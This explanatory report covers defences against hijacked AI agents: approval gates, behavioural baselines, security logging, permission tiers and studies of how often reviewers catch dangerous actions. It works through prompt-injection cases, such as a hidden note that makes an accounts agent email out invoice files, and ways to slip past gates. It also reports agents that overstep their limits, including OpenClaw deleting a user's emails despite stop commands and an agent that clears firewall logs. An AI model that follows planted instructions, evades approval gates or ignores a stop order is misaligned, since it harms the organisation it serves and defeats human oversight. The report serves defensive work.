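# Human Approval, Behavioural Baselines and Security Logging for AI Agents

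## Hijacked agents and the three controls meant to limit the damage

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as answer. For example, an agent asked about an unpaid invoice can open the ledger, find the invoice and email the supplier. Organisations now let agents work on email, files, payments and infrastructure. That access creates a security problem because text an agent reads while working can redirect it, and an attacker may have written that text. A hijacked agent uses its own legitimate access to pursue the attacker's goal.

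Three controls recur in official advice on limiting the damage from a hijacked agent. A person approves sensitive actions before they happen. Software learns what the agent normally does and flags unusual behaviour. The agent's logs go to the system that monitors the rest of the network, so the security team can notice a hijack and stop it.

### Agents, tool calls and the harness

The language model in an agent produces only text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in the agent except the model.

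The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments. A call to an email tool, for example, might specify the recipient, text and attachment. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model makes no more tool calls, and a single job may take dozens of rounds.

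For security, the useful fact is that the model cannot touch anything directly. Its tool calls pass through the harness, where ordinary code can block them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists a permission model among the eight components of a harness: a set of rules that sorts actions into automatic, needing approval, and prohibited. The sandbox does a different job. It fixes the outer boundary of what the agent can reach at all, while permissions settle which actions inside that boundary the agent may take without asking. (A tool that runs arbitrary commands weakens the arrangement, since one permitted call can then do a great many things.)

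### A planted note in a supplier's document

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent in its accounts department. The agent reads the documents that suppliers send in, checks each invoice against the purchase order, updates the ledger, and emails the supplier when the figures disagree. It has access to the invoice folder, the ledger and a company mailbox. A document then arrives with an instruction in white type on a white background, which says that to complete the reconciliation, the current invoice file must be sent to an outside address. The agent reads the instruction with the rest of the page and sends the file.

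The company is invented, but researchers test agents on similar cases. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 100 tasks in which the user asks the agent to open a file or message containing text that can pass for part of the user's instructions. In one, a handoff note presents sending an email as a condition for finishing the job, and an agent that is fooled sends what was only a local draft. In another, a hidden instruction reverses a decision recorded in a document. The agent then reports the reversed decision in its summary without mentioning the instruction, so the user has no reason to look further.

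This attack is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. When the attacker never deals with the model directly, it is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is so hard to eliminate. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including both the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice. Developers can mark the untrusted part or train the model to give it less weight, and these measures help, but the model still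 has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, extend this point with the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no rogue command to detect, and the agent often cannot check whether the claim is true. A rule strict enough to reject every false claim like this will also reject some true ones. They present this as an informal argument rather than a proof, but they also built an automated attack that manipulates the claimed context. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fixed attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time. Gavish (2026), writing from the vendor's side in *Google Workspace's continuous approach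 to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly treats prompt injection as an ongoing problem rather than one that can be solved once.

It is less clear how often planted instructions turn up in practice. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed instances on 11,700 pages, from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses. About 70% sat in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Many served purposes other than theft, such as keeping AI crawlers off a site's content or improving the site owner's reputation in AI-written summaries. In 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models, the models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, and that highest rate came from smaller models given the page as plain text. Google's own sweep of the public web found that malicious instances rose 32% between November 2025 and February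 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, which made a similar search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns.

These figures are probably a poor guide to the accounts agent's risk. They describe text left on web pages for any machine that reads them. Someone who wants a particular company's invoices can write text aimed at that company's agent and send a second document if the first fails.

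### Why the records look legitimate

Security engineers called this kind of misuse the confused deputy problem long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Any customer could run its compiler, which had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one chose the billing file, which was in that same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the company's billing records with debugging output.

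No check failed, because the compiler had the right to access the billing file, even though the customer it was acting for did not. Hardy concluded that the program carried authority from two parties and could not keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less access misuses in this way. The accounts agent is in a similar position, because it has the company's authority to send email but the supplier's note determines what that authority is used for. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Hardy's compiler could be repaired by making it state whose authority it was using for each file. David C doubts that a language model can be repaired, and calls it "inherently confusable".

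An attack like this is hard to detect. The mail server's log for that morning shows the accounts agent sending a message with an attachment from its own mailbox, under its own credentials, which it does many times a day. There was no failed login, no malware and no stolen password. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), describes a similar scenario. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. Because everything happens under a trusted identity, the audit logs appear legitimate, which delays detection.

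The accounts agent's message differs from a normal one in its context. The address is new, the attachment holds every supplier's invoices instead of just one supplier's, and no employee asked for it. None of this breaches a permission, so a defender needs something other than permission checks to detect it.

### Approval gates, baselines and the SIEM

At an approval gate, the harness holds a tool call until a person allows or refuses it. In the example, the harness might hold any email that sends an attachment to an address not on the company's supplier list, and show a clerk the recipient and the file name. The gate acts before any harm is done, whereas the other two controls may act only afterwards. Its weak point is the clerk, who may have approved two hundred harmless messages that week. Experiments can measure how often people in that position refuse a harmful one.

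A behavioural baseline describes what an account, a device or an agent normally does. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, published by ASD's ACSC in 2024, describes two parts: an analysis of how some accounts normally behave, and a set of conditions that are "always abnormal" for those accounts. For the accounts agent, the analysis might show that it writes to about sixty supplier addresses and attaches one invoice at a time. Any attempt by the agent to change its own permissions might count as always abnormal.

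User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) software builds such baselines for people and machines. Agents count as entities, but some of the warning signs in the 2024 guidance suit them poorly. Logins at odd hours and "impossible travel", where one user appears in two distant places within too short a time, are of little use for monitoring a program that runs all night in a data centre. Other signs apply well to agents, including an account reaching services it does not usually use, a large export of data and an unexpected clearing of logs. The guidance warns that any of these can be innocent, and when real hijacks are rare, innocent cases can make up most of the alerts.

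UEBA usually runs on data from a SIEM (security information and event management) platform. ASD's ACSC's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as a platform that collects, centralises and analyses log data from across a network for security purposes. The platform compares the logs with a baseline of business as usual, applies rules and filters, and raises alerts for people to investigate. Centralising the logs also lets an analyst compare the mail server's record with the agent's own record of what it had just read, and so connect the outgoing file with the supplier's document. Intruders also find it harder to cover their tracks, because a copy held elsewhere is harder to alter.

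### What the cyber agencies recommend

All three controls appear in the joint guidance on agents, which ASD's ACSC wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April 2026, and the Australian edition is from May.

The agencies advise organisations to require a person's approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, and to place checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records. They want organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. They also insist that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs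 approval. The accounts example shows why. An agent that has accepted the supplier's note as part of its task has no reason to flag the email for checking, and an attacker can always add a sentence saying that it doesn't need to be checked.

The agencies recommend monitoring agents for anomalies as they run, using rules or behavioural baselines, with detection able to trigger an alert or a pause. They also recommend logging prompts, tool calls, memory use, decisions and actions, and flagging cases where an agent's observed behaviour differs from its stated intention.

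The logs need protection from the agent. The agencies advise running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. In one of their scenarios, an update agent has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

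The guidance makes recommendations but contains no measurements, such as how often human reviewers stop a harmful action, how many hijacks a baseline catches or how many false alarms it raises. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring, that agent logs are large and often repetitive, and that methods for evaluating agent security are still immature. Their general advice is correspondingly cautious, and would limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An accounts agent that holds every supplier's invoices and can email strangers arguably exceeds that limit already, and many other agents in use probably do too.

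### A rough model of the damage

A simple formula helps to keep apart what each control can do. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

damage = hijacks × share not stopped at the gate × loss per hour × hours until containment

Approval reduces the share of hijacks that get past the gate. Logs and baselines reduce the hours until containment, which means pausing the agent, revoking its credentials and isolating whatever it touched. None of the three controls reduces the number of hijacks, because they have nothing to act on until the agent has already adopted the attacker's instruction. A partial exception is that an alert on failed tool calls may come before the attempt that works, since attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, as David C points out. The controls also don't change the loss per hour, which depends mostly on how much the agent can reach and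 can be reduced by giving it less access.

Hijacked agents can get past human approval in two ways. Some do harm through actions that nobody thought to put behind an approval gate, and others reach a gate where the reviewer approves the action. If 80% of hijacks reach a gate and reviewers refuse 75% of those, approval stops 60% of all hijacks and misses 40%. More attentive reviewers could reduce that 40%, but not below 20%, because that share of hijacks never reaches a gate.

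Suppose there are ten hijacks a year, each hijacked agent causes losses of $2,000 an hour while it stays active, and containment takes 24 hours. In a second scenario, each hijack consists of one irreversible act, such as sending out the invoice file, at a fixed cost of $30,000. All of these numbers are invented.

| Controls | Yearly damage, continuing loss | Yearly damage, one irreversible act |
|---|---|---|
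| Gate lets 40% through, containment in 24 hours | $192,000 | $120,000 |
| Gate lets 20% through, containment in 24 hours | $96,000 | $60,000 |
| Gate lets 40% through, containment in 6 hours | $48,000 | $120,000 |
| Gate lets 20% through, containment in 6 hours | $24,000 | $60,000 |

Where the loss continues, faster containment reduces it greatly, and because the terms multiply, each control saves less money once the other works well. For a single irreversible act, the hours drop out of the formula. Stopping the agent in six minutes would not bring back the invoice file. Of the three controls, only the gate can prevent that loss, unless a monitor can pause the agent before the email leaves and so act as a gate itself.

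Real hijacks will often mix the two. An agent that has sent out one file may send others, or the attacker may come back the next day with a better note. The company can then use the logs to limit further damage and identify which suppliers' data it has lost.

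## How an approval gate works

When the planted note succeeds in the accounts example, the model writes a tool call that specifies the email tool, an outside address and the invoice file. An approval gate can still hold that call before anything leaves the company.

### One email, from proposal to log

The call can be intercepted by the harness or by a proxy, a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard with one kind of request for listing the available tools and another for calling one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an MCP proxy that reads both kinds of request and checks each call against the user's rules before forwarding it. With either a harness or a proxy, the agent has to have no other route to the tool.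 If the accounts agent also holds the mailbox password and can run commands, it can bypass the gate and send the email, so the proxy should hold the password instead.

The check returns one of three results. "Allow" sends the call straight to the tool, "deny" blocks it, and "ask" holds it until a person decides. When several rules apply to one call, Yan's proxy follows the strictest one. For example, an email with an attachment both contacts someone and discloses data. If one rule allows email in general and another requires approval for attachments to unknown addresses, the invoice file is held for approval.

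The gate must store the pending call in a form that survives a restart. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, covers models that write short programs instead of making single calls. When the program reaches a tool that needs approval, the runtime records the method and its arguments and pauses. After approval, the runtime reruns the program from the start, taking the results of completed calls from a stored log instead of executing them again. It then executes the approved call and continues.

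The clerk sees the request and allows or refuses it. The call that runs must be exactly the one the clerk saw. If the agent could change the address after approval, the clerk's decision would protect nothing. File names leave a less obvious gap, because the agent could replace the contents of "october.pdf" after the clerk approves sending it and before the email goes out. The gate can prevent this by copying the file when the agent proposes the call and sending that copy.

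The gate then logs the decision. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. In Cloudflare's sample code, the approval web page passes in the reviewer's name as ordinary text ("admin" in the example), and the log stores it. To know who approved the email, a company should take the name from the reviewer's login instead.

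### Timeouts, missing rules and errors

In case nobody answers, AWS recommends a time limit on every request, after which the system notifies a second reviewer, escalates to management or falls back to a safe action, which typically means blocking the call. Cloudflare's samples send a reminder after four hours, escalate after 24 hours and set a limit of seven days. One of them raises an error if no approval came back. The introductory sample doesn't check for an approval before it processes the expense, so a developer who copies it should test what happens when the seven days run out.

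Yan's proxy sends a call to the user for approval when no rule covers it, or when the software that labels tools fails, gives an invalid answer or reports low confidence. If calls went through whenever this check failed, attackers would have a reason to make it fail.

Blocking by default delays legitimate actions. This does little harm with the accounts agent, where a genuine email to a new supplier waits until morning. But an agent that manages servers may need to restart one at 3 a.m., and blocking the restart could prolong an outage. An organisation using such an agent needs a reviewer on call, or a narrow rule that allows the restart in advance.

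### Why "confirm before acting" is not a gate

The simplest way to make an agent ask before acting is to tell it to. In the case Yan opens with, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she had connected to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent started deleting emails.

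Yue thought the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction. When a session grows too long for the model to take in, the harness compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a shorter version. In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, this removed her instruction. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed something. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, she lost hundreds of emails and had to intervene physically to stop the agent.

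Yue's instruction was text in the model's input, so it worked only while the model still had it and gave it weight. Compaction defeated the instruction by accident, but an attacker could do the same deliberately by planting a note. A rule in the harness doesn't depend on the conversation. If the harness had held every call to the delete function until Yue pressed a button, the emails would have stayed where they were even if the model had lost her instruction entirely.

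The same distinction comes up when developers build agents. In the AWS re:Post forum thread *Bedrock get user confirmation before invoking action group*, one answer says a common starting point is to tell the agent in its prompt to ask for confirmation, then recommends two product features that reliably intercept the call.

### Removing access before asking

An organisation can deny the agent permission for some actions before it decides which of the rest need approval. The clerk then gets no prompts about the denied actions and cannot approve them by mistake.

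Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, observe that agents often get unrestrained access to data and tools, including some that the request does not need. This violates the principle of least privilege, under which a program has only the access its job requires. They also explain that asking the user to approve each access would not solve the problem, because it would interrupt them constantly. A phone app can ask for the user's location when it needs it because it uses only a handful of such resources, whereas an agent may need many pieces of data for one request and often finds out which ones as it goes.

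OpenAI limited what its new agent product could access when it launched in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent's command-line tool could make only a narrow set of network requests, such as downloading images and certain public datasets. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations so that planted instructions could not extract data from it. Users can also limit access themselves, and OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, advises them to enable only the apps that the current task needs. It describes a malicious comment that tells the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's site. The agent cannot fetch the code from Gmail if Gmail is disconnected.

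The accounts agent does not need to run commands, read other departments' mail or change its own permissions. It can run on an isolated machine that reaches only the invoice folder, the ledger and the mail server. The company could also open just one supplier's folder in each session, so the planted note could expose only that supplier's invoices.

The approval gate handles the remaining actions, which the job sometimes requires and which are right or wrong depending on the circumstances. For example, an email to an unknown address may be going to a thief or to a supplier's new accountant. A permission rule that blocks the first email also blocks the second, so a person has to review it.

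### Sorting actions into tiers

Sending every remaining action to the clerk would lead to the rubber-stamping that AWS warns about, so the company has to sort the actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes sorting a browser agent's actions by how severely they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Yan's scheme also records whether an action affects other people, money or the physical world rather than the user's own environment. Such effects are often harder to reverse, because a company can correct its own ledger but cannot make a stranger delete a file.

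As a baseline, AWS lets read-only operations run without approval and requires one reviewer for low-risk changes. It sets stricter requirements for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. AWS would also adjust the level of review based on circumstances such as the request's frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies.

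A possible scheme for the accounts agent looks like this:

| Action | Impact if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Does it reach outsiders? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or purchase order | Low | Nothing to undo | No | Allow |
| Record a matched invoice in the ledger | Low to moderate | Yes, with a correcting entry | No | Allow |
| Email a listed supplier about its own invoice | Low | No, but a second email can correct it | Yes | Allow |
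| Email an attachment to an unlisted address | High | No | Yes | Ask a clerk |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Only until the next payment | Yes, through payments | Ask two people, one of whom phones the supplier |
| Send several suppliers' invoices in one email | High | No | Yes | Deny |
| Delete ledger records, edit logs or change its own permissions | High | Perhaps, from backups | No | Remove the permission |

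The second row is looser than the AWS baseline, which would require a person to review every ledger entry. The looser rule is a judgement about this company, where mistakes are easy to fix with a correcting entry, and a clerk who has to approve hundreds of routine entries will have less attention left for the occasional email.

Several rows depend on a call's arguments as well as on the tool. The same email tool appears under allow, ask and deny, so the gate checks whether the recipient is on the supplier list and whose invoices are attached. The agent must therefore be unable to edit the supplier list. Otherwise, a planted note could get the agent to add the attacker's address to the list and then send the file, and the email would pass the gate's checks.

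AWS wants ordinary code, such as a rule engine, to make the classification. A language model that reads the same document as the agent can be misled by the same note and mark the email as low-risk. AWS accepts a model's classification as an extra input, as long as fixed rules check it.

Even a good scheme will produce repetitive requests, and reviewers will want to approve some patterns in advance. AWS accepts such standing approvals for routine work if each one covers a specific command, resource or set of parameters and someone can revoke it. It advises against approving every future operation of a given type, because that removes human oversight from the whole class. Yan similarly suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could offer to allow that recipient automatically while still asking about new ones. For reversible actions, Yan also proposes a short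 countdown during which the user can cancel.

### Labelling tools automatically

A company can label the accounts agent's few tools by hand. Labelling is harder for a personal assistant that connects to dozens of services, because its tools change and their technical names may not reveal what they do. When Yan's proxy discovers a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and list of inputs, then labels it with plain consequences such as "send", "spend" or "delete". The model also labels the sensitivity of the data and any effects on outsiders. The user writes rules about the consequences, and the proxy applies them whenever the agent calls a tool with a matching label.

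To test the model's labels, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and had three people independently label 120 of them, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of the 120 to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69.0% of those 100 tools, and its main action matched for 90.0%. Simpler methods did worse. On all 120 tools, matching keywords in the name and description got the full set right for 43.3% and the main action right for 78.3%, compared with 72.5% and 90.0% for the model.

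The gap between 69% and 90% matters for a gate. If a tool creates calendar events and also emails invitations to the guests, the label "create" gets the main action right, but without "send" the user's rule about sending never applies. Yan estimated the effect by simulating a rule that forbids each category of action in turn. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of those that did not. Asking the user about low-confidence labels reduced the first figure only to 11% and raised the second to 7%. Most of the mistaken labels had high confidence, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the threshold for asking.

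The labels can also vary between runs. Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and five of the tools received different action labels across runs. The labels for ten clear cases never changed. Because the proxy stores a tool's labels once it has them, chance may determine how it treats an ambiguous tool from then on.

These numbers come from a deliberately hard set of tools and would probably be better on typical ones, but nobody in the test was trying to deceive the model. The labelling model does not receive the supplier's document, so the planted note can't reach it. It does receive descriptions written by the tool's developer, and a malicious developer could make these misleading or hide instructions in them. The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, not what a particular call will do, so they cannot distinguish an email to a known supplier from one to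 a thief. Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It seems most useful for proposing labels that a person then checks.

### Confirmation, watching and refusal in OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early consumer agent that used a web browser by reading the screen and moving a cursor. In a test without safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance across 100 typical tasks. Five of the mistakes were irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Only one of the three protections OpenAI added worked like an approval gate.

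The first was confirmation: OpenAI trained the model to ask before it finalised an action such as a purchase or an email. Across 607 test tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent that sends 50 sensitive emails would send about four without asking. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. But the model decided when to ask, so this was a well-trained version of Yue's instruction.

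In "watch mode", Operator paused automatically on sensitive sites such as email when the user became inactive or left the page. This control was built into the product, so it worked even if the model did not recognise an action as risky, but the user still had to be paying attention. As a third protection, OpenAI trained the model to refuse tasks such as banking transactions, and it refused in 94% of test cases.

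ChatGPT agent succeeded Operator in July 2025 and kept all three. OpenAI reported that the agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time when it should have, and called that figure an underestimate. For financial transactions and changes to permissions, the rate was 100%. The agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, fewer than either version of Operator. The confirmation figures come from tests of ordinary mistakes, and attacks are harder to handle. In red-team-style scenarios with planted instructions to steal data, the model, working in its visual browser, resisted 78% of attempts on data already in the conversation and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data. Those scenarios tested the model without the monitors and other safeguards around it.

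These designs are no longer current. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, a broader tool for office tasks, on 9 July 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*). That month it also closed its Atlas browser and moved some of its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension (MediaPost, 2026, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*). Coding agents rely more on rules enforced by the harness. Yan notes that Anthropic's Claude Code application enforces allow, ask and deny rules for tools, commands, file paths and web domains.

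### Gates for developers, and waits of several days

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, gives developers two ways to intercept a call. One is user confirmation, where the developer marks in advance which actions need confirmation. When the model chooses one of these actions, Bedrock returns the function and its parameters to the application, which shows them to the user. The application sends back CONFIRM or DENY, and a denied function does not run. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends this to protect against prompt injection.

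The other method is return of control, described in AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*. Bedrock hands the whole call to the developer's application, which is then responsible for carrying out the action. The application can show the call to a person, check it against other records, change the parameters or reject it. Return of control covers every action in a group, whereas user confirmation can apply to just one. AWS demonstrates both methods with an agent that helps employees request time off. The example suits them because the person chatting with the agent is also the person who should approve the request.

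The accounts agent may run overnight, and the clerk who reviews its requests isn't in the conversation. For such cases AWS suggests Step Functions, its service for running multi-step workflows. The workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval application shows the request to the reviewer, then returns the token with the reviewer's yes or no. Cloudflare's equivalent can wait for months without keeping the agent running. It can also require several approvers, and its sample code rejects a second approval from the same user.

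If the wait is long, the facts may change before the answer comes. The agent may propose an email on Thursday and the clerk may approve it on Monday, after the supplier has sent a corrected invoice or reported a break-in. It is safer to run the rules again just before the call executes, and to give sensitive approvals a short expiry even where the software can hold them for a year.

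## How often people and automatic reviewers stop a harmful action

Once the gate holds the accounts agent's email, a clerk or, increasingly, another language model decides whether to refuse it. Most measurements of both kinds of reviewer come from coding agents, whose users can face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day. A typical prompt shows a shell command, a line of text that makes the computer run a program, delete files or send data over the network.

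### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscription plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier built on a language model reviews the actions instead. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes an experiment that compared the two kinds of reviewer.

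Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

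| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the tester and the classifier approved it, 110 dangerous commands would still have run, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. Adding the tester raises the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, although six catches is a small sample.

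The order of review matters more than the number of reviewers. If the classifier sent the 937 commands it blocked to the tester for a final decision, and the tester decided as before, the tester would release 800 of them and the gate would stop only 137. People might look harder at a rare prompt that carried a warning, but the experiment did not test that.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all permission prompts in ordinary use, so testers late in a session refused clearly dangerous commands hardly more often than users refuse prompts in general. But fatigue explains only part of the low refusal rate, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early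 in a session. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the swapped prompt at random, and some of the decline may come from differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who did not.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a live database. But they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have helped them. Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it gives no figure for the harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the same sessions. That figure matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands when prompts interrupt other work, but weaker evidence about someone whose main job is to review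 a few important requests.

The rough model of damage assumes that 80% of hijacks reach a gate and that reviewers stop 60% of all hijacks. If reviewers refused as rarely as the testers did, they would stop only about 11%. At the classifier's refusal rate, the gate would stop about 71%, if the results on shell commands also held in an accounts department.

### Why a 97% approval rate can be reasonable

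Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August announcement. Anthropic had put the figure at 93% in March. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users aren't paying attention.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the real requests it received. The same reviewer refused 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent did something harmful that went beyond its instructions. An approval rate mostly reflects what agents ask for, so to measure how carefully a reviewer checks requests, an experimenter has to insert some that are known to be harmful, as Anthropic's vendor did.

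Alongside the 97% approval rate, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so users do push back on some requests. But a plan is an explanation in ordinary language, presented at a natural stopping point, and a user may reject it simply because they prefer another approach. The gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates therefore reflects differences both in how much attention users pay and in how much they have to object to.

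Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggest that people have reasons for varying their scrutiny. They decided whether to grant permission based on the scope and risk of the action, the task and the environment. How closely they monitored the agent depended on trust, time and fatigue. It is sensible for a developer to quickly approve a test run on disposable files.

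In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for requests to read secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, so reading code carefully and reading permission requests carefully seem to be separate habits.

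Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review. The figures are self-reports from volunteers and may misstate how often this happens, but they make it doubtful that awareness training alone would fix the problem.

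### People did better with requests in plain language

Yan tested 113 US residents who did not work in software and so were closer to the accounts clerk. In August 2026 each of them supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a requested ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

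Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

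| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment for the actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than the design with a model. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan later added participants to the rules group without random assignment, but the first difference was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, in the original randomised sample.

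The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They chose "never" for only 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the agent tries to act, and participants approved most of the overreach when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The problem was clearest in the private-information category, where every action was overreach. Choosing "never" would have blocked them all without hindering a task, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

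Why people in this group approved so many of the requests they saw is less clear. Selection explains part of the difference, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the people answering those prompts were the more permissive ones. But selection cannot explain why the group blocked less overall, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel that the rules already protect them, but Yan's data cannot confirm this or rule it out. Participants in all three groups reported high control over the assistant, so feeling in control is a poor indicator of how well someone is protected.

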